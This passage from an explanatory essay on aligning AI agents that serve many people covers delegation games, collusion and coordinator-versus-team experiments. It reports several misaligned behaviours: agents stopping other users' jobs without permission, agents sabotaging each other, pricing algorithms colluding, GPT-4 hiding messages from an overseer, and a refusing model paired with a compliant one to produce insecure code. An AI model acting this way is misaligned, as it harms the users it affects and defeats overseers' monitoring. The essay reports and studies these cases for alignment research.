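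Loyal AIs may also do better if they meet every day. Suppose each books modestly until the other is greedy, and greedily for ever after. Cheating gains an owner 3 points once (9 instead of 6) and costs 3 points on every later day (3 instead of 6). If each day counts $\gamma$ times as much as the day before it, cheating doesn't pay when

$$\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma} \ge 3, \quad\text{that is, when } \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

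So two loyal AIs can keep booking modestly if tomorrow counts at least half as much as today. But each has to expect the other to play this way. If each expects the other to be greedy every day, each still does best by being greedy too.

### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) presents a formal model of this setting. A *delegation game* has $n$ principals and $n$ AIs, one for each principal, and only the AIs act. Each outcome has a payoff for each principal and a payoff for each AI, measured by the objective that the AI actually pursues. *Welfare* is the average payoff. The model is mainly about the principals' loss, which is the highest welfare they could have had minus the welfare they get.

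Four measures, each running from 0 to 1, describe the AIs:

- *Individual alignment* compares an AI's payoffs with its principal's. Doubling all of someone's payoffs, or adding 5 to each, doesn't change what they prefer, so the method first puts both sets on a common scale. The measure is then 1 minus half the distance between them. It is 1 for identical preferences and 0 for opposite ones.
- *Individual capability* is the share of the payoff still open to an AI, given what the others do, that it manages to get. An AI that could get anything from 1 to 3 and gets 2 scores 0.5.
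- *Collective alignment* is how close each AI's payoffs are to the welfare of the whole group of AIs. It is 1 if they all have the same preferences and 0 if one AI's gain is always another's equal loss.
- *Collective capability* is how far the AIs get from their worst equilibrium towards their best joint result. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices at which no AI could do better by changing its own choice alone.

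Ana's and Ben's loyal AIs score 1 for both individual alignment and individual capability. Their collective capability is 0 because they end up at the only equilibrium, where both are greedy. Their collective alignment is 0.07 by the distance measure in Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, so the two AIs are almost pure rivals even though both could gain by cooperating. If each disobedient AI cares only about making its own booking modest, their individual alignment is only 0.16, but they still produce the best joint result.

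The main theorem puts a ceiling on the principals' loss. If the AIs' payoffs are on the same scale as their principals', it comes to

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{4K}{n}\sum_i \hat m_i\,(1-\mathrm{IA}_i) \;+\; (w_0 - w_\epsilon) \;+\; (1-\mathrm{CC})(w_* - w_0).$$

Here $\mathrm{IA}_i$ is the individual alignment of AI $i$, $\mathrm{CC}$ is the AIs' collective capability, $\hat m_i$ is the strength of principal $i$'s preferences, and $K$ is a constant that depends on how we measure distance. The AIs' best possible welfare is $w_*$, their welfare at the worst equilibrium is $w_0$, and their lowest possible welfare given the mistakes that their individual capabilities allow is $w_\epsilon$. The three terms are the possible losses from disloyalty, from individual mistakes and from failure to cooperate.

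For the loyal AIs, the first two terms are zero and the third is $(1-0)(6-3) = 3$, which equals Ana and Ben's average loss. For the disobedient AIs, the upper bound on the loss is well over 10 points, although Ana and Ben lose nothing and no outcome in this game could make them lose more than 3. The theorem gives a guarantee for well-aligned AIs but little information about badly aligned ones, which may or may not do harm.

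A separate bound depends on collective alignment, which is how alike people's preferences are. If Ana and Ben could both have their favourite outcome at once, they would average 9, but the best real outcome gives them an average of 6. The more alike their preferences are, the smaller this gap can be.

Even AIs with nearly the same preferences can lose almost all the possible gains. Suppose Ana's and Ben's AIs each ask for a number of hours from 2 to 100. If they ask for the same number, both owners get it. Otherwise, the owner whose AI asked for less gets that lower number plus 2 hours, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. If both AIs ask for 100, both owners get 100. But Ana's AI could then get her 101 by asking for 99, Ben's could respond by asking for 98, and so on until both ask for 2, which is the only equilibrium. As the upper limit grows, the two owners' payoffs become almost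 identical across outcomes, while the share of the possible gains that they lose approaches 100 per cent. Sourbut and colleagues proved that games like this exist even with perfectly loyal and individually capable AIs. Real negotiators might well stop before they reach 2, which would benefit both owners.

The four measures can vary independently, since every combination of scores occurs in some game. An evaluator therefore cannot tell from an AI's loyalty alone how well it will cooperate with others.

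Even perfect scores for loyalty and both kinds of capability guarantee only that the outcome is Pareto-efficient for the principals, not that it has the highest welfare. When the AIs strike a deal, they may in effect give Ana's payoffs more weight than Ben's, so the problem of choosing weights for a shared AI also arises with separate AIs.

In simulations of small random games, with about ten outcomes each, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures. Alignment mattered more than capability, probably because cooperation is easy in games that small. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from limited observations. If two AIs always settle on the same outcome, an observer can't tell what better outcome they missed.

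### When no set of instructions is stable

A delegation game takes the AIs' objectives as fixed. But in practice, Ana will take Ben's instructions into account when choosing her own, and he will do the same. They may not settle on a pair of instructions, because there may be no pair that neither wants to change.

*Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) revisits an example that the economist Roger Myerson published in 1982. The paper is about firms and teams, not AI, but the structure is the same. Two principals each have one agent. Each agent privately learns whether its situation is of type A or type B, which are equally likely, and reports the type to its principal. Each principal fixes a rule in advance that turns the report into one of three actions: A, B or a safe action, C.

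A principal gets 6 if the action matches the true type, 0 if it is the wrong one of A and B, and 5 for playing the safe action, C. An agent gets 1 for a match and nothing for C. Agent 1 gets 2 for a mismatch if the other principal plays A or B, and 1 if the other principal plays C. Agent 2 gets 2 for a mismatch if the other principal plays C, and 1 otherwise. An agent who would get 2 from a mismatch has a reason to lie, so its principal can't rely on the agent's report.

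The principals then chase each other in a circle:

1. If principal 2 always plays safe, agent 1 gains nothing by lying, so principal 1 acts on the reports and gets 6.
2. Once principal 1 acts on reports, agent 2 gains nothing by lying either, so principal 2 starts acting on reports too.
3. Now agent 1 would gain by lying, so principal 1 retreats to the safe action and gets 5.
4. Now agent 2 would gain by lying, so principal 2 also retreats, and they are back at the first step.

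Myerson showed that rules that choose actions at random don't help. A tiny change in one principal's rule can still suddenly make the other principal's agent unreliable.

Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if agents tell the truth whenever lying would gain them no more than some small amount. If that amount is 0.05, the example has an equilibrium in which principal 1 acts on the report half the time and plays safe otherwise, while principal 2 acts on it 10 per cent of the time. An AI trained to have even a slight preference for honest reports might satisfy the truth-telling condition. The non-existence result also depends on an assumption about what the principals expect agents to do after a change of rules, and other economists have found an equilibrium in the same example by relaxing it.

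None of this would arise with perfectly loyal AIs, which have no reason to lie to their principals. When loyalty is imperfect, whether Ana can trust her own AI may depend on what Ben has told his. Testing her AI in isolation wouldn't reveal this.

### Conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses *conflict* for any outcome that is not Pareto-efficient among AIs whose goals differ but are not completely opposed. Two greedy bookings count as conflict, even though neither AI is hostile. *Collusion* means AI systems cooperating in ways people don't want.

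AI systems can cause conflict by removing practical limits on selfishness. Few people would call every restaurant to keep their options open for Friday, but an assistant could book a table at each one in minutes and cancel all but one later. If everyone's assistant did this, restaurants would appear fully booked days ahead but end up half empty on Friday.

In a 2024 test called GovSim, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. The problem persists in newer models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Anthropic in which Claude agents with incompatible goals escalated to sabotage.

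Better models won't necessarily stop AI systems from missing deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller's AI would accept 80 euros for a bicycle and a buyer's AI would pay 100, but neither knows the other's limit. The seller's AI asks for 110 in case the buyer is rich, and the buyer's AI offers 70 in case the seller is desperate. If both hold out, they miss a deal that would have suited both owners. Each demand can be a sensible gamble even for a very capable negotiator. The deal is lost because each side has a reason to hide its limit.

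Collusion needs the same skills as cooperation. Ana's and Ben's AIs stay modest because a single lapse would lead to permanent greed. The same threat can keep prices high if the AIs belong to rival shops. Many German petrol stations began to use pricing algorithms in 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study which found that margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed and could respond to each other, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. The researchers inferred collusion from the margins; they didn't observe any agreement. Station owners needn't have asked for one, because an algorithm can learn by trial and error that price cuts are unprofitable. Pricing agents also colluded in the Anthropic study.

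Whether gas stations' pricing algorithms are collectively aligned depends on who counts as a principal. The algorithms raised profits for the station owners who used them, at the expense of drivers. They would count as well aligned under a standard that considers only the owners, their principals.

Safety methods that use one AI to check another also fail if the two collude, and people may not be able to detect collusion by reading their messages. In one experiment in the report, GPT-4 hid a message in innocent-looking text and got it past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time, without being trained to do so. GPT-3.5 succeeded 18 per cent of the time.

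### Harm that no single developer caused

Damage caused by many AI systems together is harder to investigate than damage caused by one company's AI, because there may be no obvious developer to start with and each may have acted reasonably on its own.

Critch and Krueger imagine that one group deploys a powerful system for managing machine-learning projects. The system lacks some crucial ability, so it isn't dangerous. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm that supplies that ability, and the system finds it and uses it. The result is an AI that humanity can't stop and that nobody designed as a whole or tried to align. Even if people in both groups saw this coming, each group might have had commercial reasons to carry on. Critch and Krueger compare this to countries that keep emitting carbon because each gains from its own emissions.

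In one experiment, researchers paired a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that didn't. They gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to the first and the simple but harmful parts to the second. When asked to write code with security holes, either model alone succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but together they succeeded 43 per cent of the time. Testing either model's safety on its own would not have revealed what the two could do together.

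The law isn't ready for such cases. Legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care, and it is still unclear what care the developer or user of an AI agent owes to other people. If several agents contributed to a harm, a court must also divide the responsibility. Under the existing doctrine of joint and several liability, the victim can recover full damages from any liable party, and the liable parties settle the shares among themselves, but this doesn't help if no party is liable.

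### Machines that deal only with machines

A group of AIs may also reach a stable arrangement that has no place for people. Critch and Krueger tell the story of Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors pay specialists to make their pages rank higher in search results, so she first hands over the layout, then the headlines and finally the writing. Nobody forces her to give up this work, but each step is profitable for her.

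To study this, they use *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program to play on their behalf, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's. This differs from an ordinary equilibrium, in which nobody wants to change their action. An equilibrium is *human-compatible* if one of the programs is an accurate model of a human being, so that a person could fill that role and nobody would gain by replacing her.

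People could lose their place because they are slower or make worse decisions, but also because nobody can read their minds. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single prisoner's dilemma, by proving in advance that the other will cooperate too. Ana's and Ben's AIs could both book modestly on this basis and get 6 each. But if Ben books by hand, Ana's AI has no code to read and can't verify his good intentions, so it books greedily. Ben would do better to hand the job to a machine. Critch and Krueger suggest giving AI systems good predictive models of people, which might let trustworthy people prove that they can be trusted. They admit that work on stable arrangements could also help machines form ones that are bad for us.

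### Copies that all choose alike

When many people use the same model, their AIs may make the same choice without communicating. This sometimes helps. If Ana's and Ben's AIs are copies that are certain to choose alike, they can only get 6 each or 3 each, so each copy has a reason to book modestly. Philosophers disagree about whether that reasoning is sound, since Ana's AI does nothing to cause Ben's to be modest. Choosing alike also helps only where everyone should do the same thing.

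In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), fifty agents running the small model GPT-5.4 mini each chose between two identical roads every day. A road used by $n$ of the $N$ travellers takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes. The average trip is shortest when the agents split evenly, which takes everyone 60 minutes. If each agent chose by coin toss, the average would be 60.8 minutes.

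Each day the agents received a tip about which road had been less crowded the day before. With the tip alone, the mean travel time was 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were likely to see the same information and switch to that road, and the mean rose to 95 minutes. About 96 per cent of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. They kept doing so for 100 rounds, even though they could see how long their own journeys took. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone.

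This failure differs from the one on the shared computer, where each AI did the best it could for its owner. On the road, almost every agent served its owner poorly, and a better decision by any one of them would have helped both its owner and the group. In the terms of the delegation game, the agents' individual capability was close to 0.

The size of the effect varies by model. The warning also made agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the emptier road more often, but it added only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. Turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.4 mini's average with the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But reasoning didn't always prevent crowding. Agents using the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even without the warning, and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts asked the agents to consider how others might react, which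 may have encouraged this kind of overthinking.

People did much better. Groups of 20 volunteers who received the same tip and warning averaged 62 minutes. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently did the opposite, which may have helped to keep the roads balanced, though the experiment didn't test this. Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and agents in groups of 20, with these mean travel times in minutes:

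| Agents in the group | People | Agents | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |
| 20 | – | 96 | 96 |

In a group of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. They averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. The average for the whole group, 71 minutes, doesn't show this gap. If the agents had been driving for clients, the clients would have had the slower trips. The unmixed groups played at other times and with different incentives, so comparisons within the mixed groups are more reliable than comparisons with the unmixed ones.

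The same three researchers found a related failure when the information was true. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so eight of the nine jobs could succeed. Server A had just recovered from a failure, and every agent saw a record proving the recovery.

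With four of the five models, nearly all the agents chose A, so B received few or no jobs and about six jobs succeeded on average. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose the smaller server, B, and completed 4.9 jobs on average. The agents again served their own interests poorly, since when eight others choose A, a ninth job has a two-in-three chance of succeeding there but is certain to succeed at B.

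Nine agents that see the same thing and can't communicate can do little better than spread themselves by chance. If each chose A with a probability of about 0.74, they would complete 7.4 jobs on average. None of the models reached this average. Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing didn't solve the problem.

Some of them did better when each agent saw something different. The researchers gave every agent a random number without explaining its purpose. GPT-6.1 Sol's average rose from 6.0 jobs to 7.4, and Gemini's from 4.9 to 7.4. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna hardly changed. When all nine agents in a group got the same number, Sol completed 5.1 jobs, fewer than with no number, because whole groups sometimes moved to the small server together. An explicit rule that used the numbers to assign each agent to a server worked for Haiku as well.

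Agents can all make the same choice without harm when there is room for everyone. When there were six jobs left instead of nine, or a second chance to send them, Haiku's agents still all chose A and lost nothing. A designer therefore needs to compare the demand that a shared model creates with the capacity available.

### Who is served by which AI

In most of these examples, each person has one AI, as in Sourbut and colleagues' model. Real deployments have other patterns, and each changes what can go wrong.

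Some people will have several AIs. If Ana has three and Ben has one, her AIs may interfere with each other as well as with Ben's. But having more AIs can also be an advantage: if a booking system accepts one booking per AI, Ana can make three bookings and Ben only one. A limit of one booking per person would be fairer, but the system would need a reliable way to find out whom each AI works for.

Shared AIs may also overlap. Suppose Maya and Tom share an assistant at home, while Tom and his manager share another at work. The home assistant plans for Tom to cook on Friday, and the work assistant books him for a call at the same hour. Each may have balanced the wishes of its own two principals perfectly. If the two assistants cooperate to fix the clash, and each brings the sum of its principals' payoffs to the table, they will maximise

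$$(u_{\text{Maya}} + u_{\text{Tom}}) + (u_{\text{Tom}} + u_{\text{manager}}),$$

in which Tom counts twice. Neither assistant has favoured him, and nobody decided that he should matter more. He just belongs to two groups.

One party can also be a principal of every system. When two driverless taxis from the same company meet at a junction, each serves its own passenger, and both serve the company. Critch and Krueger point out that a carmaker has to protect each passenger well enough to keep them as a customer, while making sure its cars don't collectively cause traffic jams. As the common principal, the company has a motive and the means to make the cars cooperate. It can also use that power for its own benefit, for example by sending all its passengers past a shop it owns.

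Finally, some people will have no AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that people with strong agents may out-negotiate or exploit those with weak agents or none, and that the gap could widen if better performance costs more with each use. The five people who shared the roads with 15 agents had the opposite experience, but only because the agents were bad at the task and the people could watch and adapt. A tenant bargaining with a landlord's expert negotiating AI is unlikely to have those advantages. She also isn't a principal of any system in the negotiation, so a standard of collective alignment that counts only principals would leave her out.

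## When one setting can be treated as another

Ana and Ben's two AIs would be easier to align if Ana and Ben were one person, or if the two AIs were one system. A designer can try to simplify the problem by treating the people as a single principal, treating the AIs as a single system, or replacing the separate AIs with a *coordinator*, one AI that serves every user. If these simplifications always worked, there would be little need to distinguish four settings.

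### Merging the people

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, gave conditions under which a group's preferences are a weighted sum of its members' preferences. The theorem is about lotteries, in which each possible outcome has a known probability that everyone accepts. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions:

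- *Consistent group.* The group's ranking of lotteries obeys expected utility theory. In other words, each outcome has a value to the group, and the group prefers whichever lottery has the higher average value.
- *Consistent members.* Each member's own ranking obeys the theory too.
- *Pareto condition.* If every member ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, so does the group. If some member also strictly prefers A, the group strictly prefers it.

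If all three hold, the group ranks every lottery $p$ by

$$V(p) = \sum_i w_i \sum_x p(x)\,u_i(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$, $u_i(x)$ is its value to person $i$, and every weight $w_i$ is positive.

The proof starts from the Pareto condition, under which the group must be indifferent between two lotteries if every member is. The group's value for a lottery therefore depends only on each member's average payoff. Because the group is consistent, its value for a coin toss between two lotteries is halfway between its values for each. The only formulas with both properties are weighted sums of these payoffs, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

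The theorem rules out the egalitarian criterion, which ranks options only by how well the worst-off person does. Suppose a shared AI tosses a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben gets the greedy booking. Whoever loses gets 1, so a group that judges by final outcomes values the coin toss at 1 and prefers two greedy bookings, which give both people 3. But Ana and Ben both prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them 5 on average, so this group violates the Pareto condition. If the group instead judges by each person's average, it values the coin toss at 5 but each of its two possible results at 1, which is inconsistent because a lottery can't be worth more than its best prize.

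Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so it can't settle how much Ben should matter. It's also unclear whether the payoffs measure people's well-being. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the payoffs may not, because they come from people's choices between lotteries. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about words. Others doubt that a group has to be consistent in Harsanyi's sense. With equal weights, the coin toss is exactly as good as giving Ana the greedy booking, since the payoffs add up to 10 either way, but many people would think the coin toss fairer.

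The bigger problem for shared AI systems is that people often disagree about probabilities. In the earlier bet, the weather decides who gets the greedy booking. Ana and Ben both prefer this bet to two modest bookings because their forecasts differ. By the Pareto condition, the group should prefer it too. But a consistent group that counts them equally must reject the bet, because it produces a total of 10 points in any weather and two modest bookings produce 12. Such a group therefore violates the Pareto condition, even though each member is consistent.

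Choosing other weights or a compromise forecast doesn't solve this in general. Nakamura (2025, *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*) recounts earlier proofs that if members' beliefs differ, a consistent group that meets the Pareto condition must follow one member alone. Nakamura then lets people be unsure of the probabilities and find some more plausible than others. The group still has to ignore somebody unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone finds most plausible. Suppose the chances of sunshine that Ana finds most plausible run from 50 to 70 per cent, and Ben's run from 60 to 80. These ranges overlap, so the group can count both people. But if Ana's single most plausible figure is 60 per cent and Ben's is 61, the group must give one of them a weight of zero.

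Real groups will rarely agree that closely, so they have to give something up. They can drop the Pareto condition in cases where people agree on a plan only because they disagree about the facts, which economists call *spurious unanimity*. Greaves cites the argument that people are entitled to their own tastes, but that their beliefs about the world deserve less deference. A group that accepts this can have fixed weights and one forecast, but it will sometimes refuse a bet that all its members want. The alternative is to let members gain or lose weight as their forecasts succeed or fail, as in Critch's result, but then the merged principal's priorities depend on how events turn out.

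*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives an example where treating different people's goals as one is a good approximation. Two driverless cars on the same road may each gain a little from a risky overtaking manoeuvre, but both lose far more from a crash, so their passengers' goals are close enough to merge. Even with such similar goals, the cars can still crash if they both swerve towards the same side.

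Even a perfect weighted sum only gives a group one set of goals. It doesn't meet the other conditions for counting as one principal, so most of the difficulty remains for a company whose directors distrust each other.

### Merging the AIs

Critch and Krueger advise against treating a fleet of AIs as a single agent because doing so hides two problems that a designer has to solve: how much freedom each unit can have without harming the group's work, and how to divide responsibilities among the units.

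Separate AIs may also be unable to do what a single one could. Suppose Ana's computer has one priority slot tonight, and she has two jobs, each with an even chance of being urgent. She gets 10 if an urgent job takes the slot and nothing otherwise. If both jobs claim it, the computer rejects both. A single AI that can see both jobs succeeds whenever at least one is urgent, which is 75 per cent of the time, so Ana averages 7.5. If each job has its own AI that can see only that job, and the two AIs can't communicate, the best average they can achieve is 5. They can reach it by each claiming the slot when its own job is urgent, but they collide when both jobs are.

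The first AI could fix this by telling the second, in one short message, whether its job is urgent. Treating the AIs as one is therefore reasonable when they can share everything relevant in time and have a plan for using it. Two AIs that agreed on such a plan beforehand would serve Ana as well as one. Without such a plan, a designer who assumed they would act as one would overestimate their value by half.

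Critch and Krueger also point out that there is a well-developed theory of how a single rational agent pursues a goal, but no equally good one for a team. They think such a theory would also need to represent at least communication and *norms*, which are rules that members follow to keep the group working even when breaking them might seem to serve the goal. In their example, Alice insists on checking Bob's newsletter before he sends it. They may both want a good newsletter, but she may doubt his judgement or his loyalty, or just want others to know that she approved it. If we describe the two as one agent that wants a good newsletter, we can't explain the check or predict what would happen without it.

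Faster computers won't necessarily remove the separation. Critch and Krueger expect physical limits on communication to keep large systems divided into parts that share little information with each other. If the AIs work for different people, merging them also requires a set of weights to determine how much each person's goals count.

### Replacing separate AIs with a coordinator

A coordinator avoids these difficulties by replacing many AIs that serve many people with one AI that serves them all. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested the benefit of this by giving the same tasks to a coordinator and to teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could send messages, and the paper calls the others silent teams.

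They built 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. In every environment, people's requests competed for something scarce, but a sensible compromise was possible. They turned 74 of the scenarios into a benchmark called MAMUBench, leaving out the three from the merge queue described below. The table gives the average results for the two Claude models, as percentages of the best possible result. The teams in the table could send messages.

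| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Personal assistant | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The coordinator did better every time, but the reasons differed from one environment to another.

Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent to manage their computing jobs overnight, and all the jobs drew on one shared budget. The agents had to infer each job's importance from what its owner wrote. In one scenario, Nadia needed test results for a launch review on Monday, while Rosa's jobs were for an experiment she hadn't scheduled yet. Four people's jobs needed 288 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), but the budget was 100 million.

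The jobs started automatically, so doing nothing was a bad plan. If nobody had stopped any jobs in that scenario, they would have used up the budget in a little over five hours, but most needed fifteen hours. Across the scenarios, silent teams running Opus 5 reached only 7 per cent of the best possible result, and those running Sonnet 5 reached 2 per cent.

In larger teams, most agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility in teams that serve one person. The GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite fault. They stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5's agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a high total score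 can hide behaviour that users would resent.

Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead, an agent with no jobs of its own that directed the others. This improved the Claude teams at every size, whether the lead controlled the jobs itself or only gave advice. When they also told the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight people beat the coordinator. The comparison wasn't equal, though, because they had told the lead to put the budget where it did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, but had told the coordinator to do its best for everyone. The score measured total value, so a coordinator that tried to be fair would have lost points.

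In the merge queue, four developers each wanted a fix added to a shared program before a deadline, but there were too few machines to test all the fixes in time. When teams merged two fixes, they merged the more valuable one first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the coordinator.

In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without further guidance lowered Opus 5's result from 65 to 38 per cent and Sonnet 5's from 55 to 44. Knowing the release manager's order of priority helped. When the lead and all the agents knew it, and the lead immediately dropped the lowest-priority fix, both models averaged 97 per cent. Opus 5's agents did about as well without a lead if they knew the order. These tests used only about five runs per scenario, so small differences between the remedies mean little.

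Urgent patients phoned a fully booked clinic. There were between 17 and 52 agents, one for each caller. To fit an urgent patient in, an agent had to move a routine patient and find that person another appointment. A run counted as a success for an urgent patient only if both patients got suitable bookings.

In half the scenarios, the caller gave all the important facts at once. In the rest, they were spread across different calls. For example, Dennis, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones to move next week's blood test. Later his daughter phones about her inhaler and mentions that a dentist has just put Dennis on an antibiotic. Neither call sounds urgent, but the clinic's rule is to test a patient's blood on the day he starts a drug that can interact with warfarin. The table gives success rates as percentages.

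| Model | Coordinator, facts together | Team, facts together | Coordinator, facts scattered | Team, facts scattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3 | 71.1 | 84.6 | 70.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7 | 85.2 | 59.6 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.8 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.9 | 89.6 | 70.2 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 92.1 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 67.9 |

Scattering the facts hurt GPT-5.6 Sol's teams badly but hardly affected Opus 5's. For 80 per cent of the patients that Opus 5's teams missed in the scattered scenarios, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The agents often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving somebody's routine appointment. Sonnet 5's agents more often offered an alternative, such as a place on the waiting list or advice on self-care.

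Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent three further instructions: not to send an urgent patient away without a same-day booking, to act on information about a patient even if it comes from another caller, and to book before ending the call. Across all 24 scenarios, the success rate of Opus 5's teams rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3. Sonnet 5's teams rose from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent, above their coordinator's 74.2.

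This is strong evidence that having separate agents was not what limited the teams. They already had the tools and information to succeed almost every time, but they had the wrong priorities and didn't follow through. Even a perfect coordinator could have beaten Opus 5's instructed teams by only 4.7 points. But this doesn't show that teams are better than coordinators, because the coordinator never received the new instructions and might have improved as much. The original gap may also be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could do well.

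One authority could also give every agent the same instructions. In the example Paliskara and colleagues publish, each agent's prompt describes it as a desk at the clinic and gives it the clinic's procedures. The callers had different needs, but the clinic had already decided that urgent medical need came first. In that respect, the setting is close to one in which many AIs serve one institution.

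**The personal assistant.** Groups of 4, 8 or 16 people arranged a shared meal or trip, and one of them had a particular request. In one scenario, Darius, who has coeliac disease, wanted two cheap gluten-free side dishes so that his colleagues could spend more of the budget on their own dinners. The score was the percentage of runs in which the final order or booking met the request.

The agents usually passed the request on, but often too late. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that confirmed the order or booking. But the request had reached that agent's working context in only 47 to 67 per cent of these runs, because the agent could confirm before its new messages arrived. Even agents that had the request in context respected it only 56 to 68 per cent of the time. Teams also often undid parts of the order that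 somebody had asked for, and more than half of the Claude teams' runs included an unsupported claim about a person, as judged by another AI.

Letting only a lead confirm the order didn't help here. When the researchers reran failed runs with Opus 5 this way, 47.4 per cent succeeded, about the same as the 45.5 per cent that succeeded with no changes. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1 per cent. For Sonnet 5, the same check raised it from 30.3 to 62.3 per cent. House rules against changing other people's items or ordering too early helped less. With these rules, Opus 5's teams respected the request in 58 per cent of new runs, compared with 88 per cent for the coordinator.

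The remedy differed from case to case. The budget teams needed someone to set priorities, the developers needed to know the order of priority, the clinic's agents needed firmer instructions, and the assistants needed to read their messages. A company could try a fix of this kind before replacing everyone's agent with a coordinator.

### What a coordinator costs

Part of the coordinator's advantage in the experiments came from having more information than the separate assistants. In the dinner scenario, it could open every colleague's notes on food and health, including the date of Darius's diagnosis, while each separate assistant started with only its own user's notes. People may not want to give a shared system that much access. If Darius left his illness out of his notes to keep it out of a system that served his whole office, the coordinator could order him something that made him sick.

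Someone also has to choose the coordinator's weights. In the shared-budget task, Paliskara and colleagues assigned a value to each job and a weight to each user's priority, then scored the total. Their instructions to one version of the lead included the line "A zero allocation is a normal, defensible outcome". A zero allocation is reasonable for Rosa, who said her jobs could wait until Friday. It is harder to defend to someone who gets nothing every night because their work always ranks last. If that person would do better with their own agent, they have a good reason to leave.

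The simulated users were also honest, so the experiments measure only how well a coordinator uses honest requests. In the merge queue, one developer admitted that the work depending on his fix wasn't due until later in the month, which put him last. Real people would soon notice that a shared system puts urgent requests first and start describing everything as urgent. Fickinger and colleagues' results on misleading demonstrations suggest that this is hard to prevent.

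Finally, with a coordinator, everyone depends on one system. Suppose an AI fails on 1 per cent of days. If four people each have their own AI and the failures are independent, all four lose service on the same day only once in 100 million days on average. If they share a coordinator, they all lose it on 1 day in 100. Each person loses the same number of days on average either way, so the difference matters only when losing everything at once is especially bad, as it would be for a hospital's four wards. Separate AIs offer less protection if they are copies of one model, because the same fault may affect them all. Critch and Krueger warn that institutions that rely on each other can be similarly fragile, and that those that work together closely may collude against the public or fall into groupthink.

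On the other hand, they see benefits in sharing a powerful system. Companies or states that have a say in it have less reason to race to build their own. And if two groups each tend to take risks for causes that only that group cares about, giving both a say may restrain each one, because both would suffer from a public disaster.

A coordinator is most attractive when people already share information and accept a common order of priorities, as hospital wards may. It is a poor fit for a landlord and a tenant, who each want an agent that keeps their limits private and takes their side. They may still accept some shared rules, such as having both agents read the final contract before either signs it.

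### Does the fourth setting add anything?

A commenter in an online forum argues that many AIs serving many people is hardly a separate problem, because people who share one AI already have to compromise, trust each other and share control, and several AIs that serve one person already have to communicate and cooperate. On this view, this setting has problems of its own only when something obstructs communication among the people or among the AIs, which the commenter says could happen in the future.

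Some of the evidence supports this. Many of the failures in *Worse Together* don't obviously depend on having several users. Agents that leave the work to others, or place an order before reading their messages, could do the same if they all worked for Ana. Paliskara and colleagues tested a coordinator, teams and, in two environments, a single agent serving one owner. But they didn't test a team of agents that all served one owner, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from having several people rather than several AIs.

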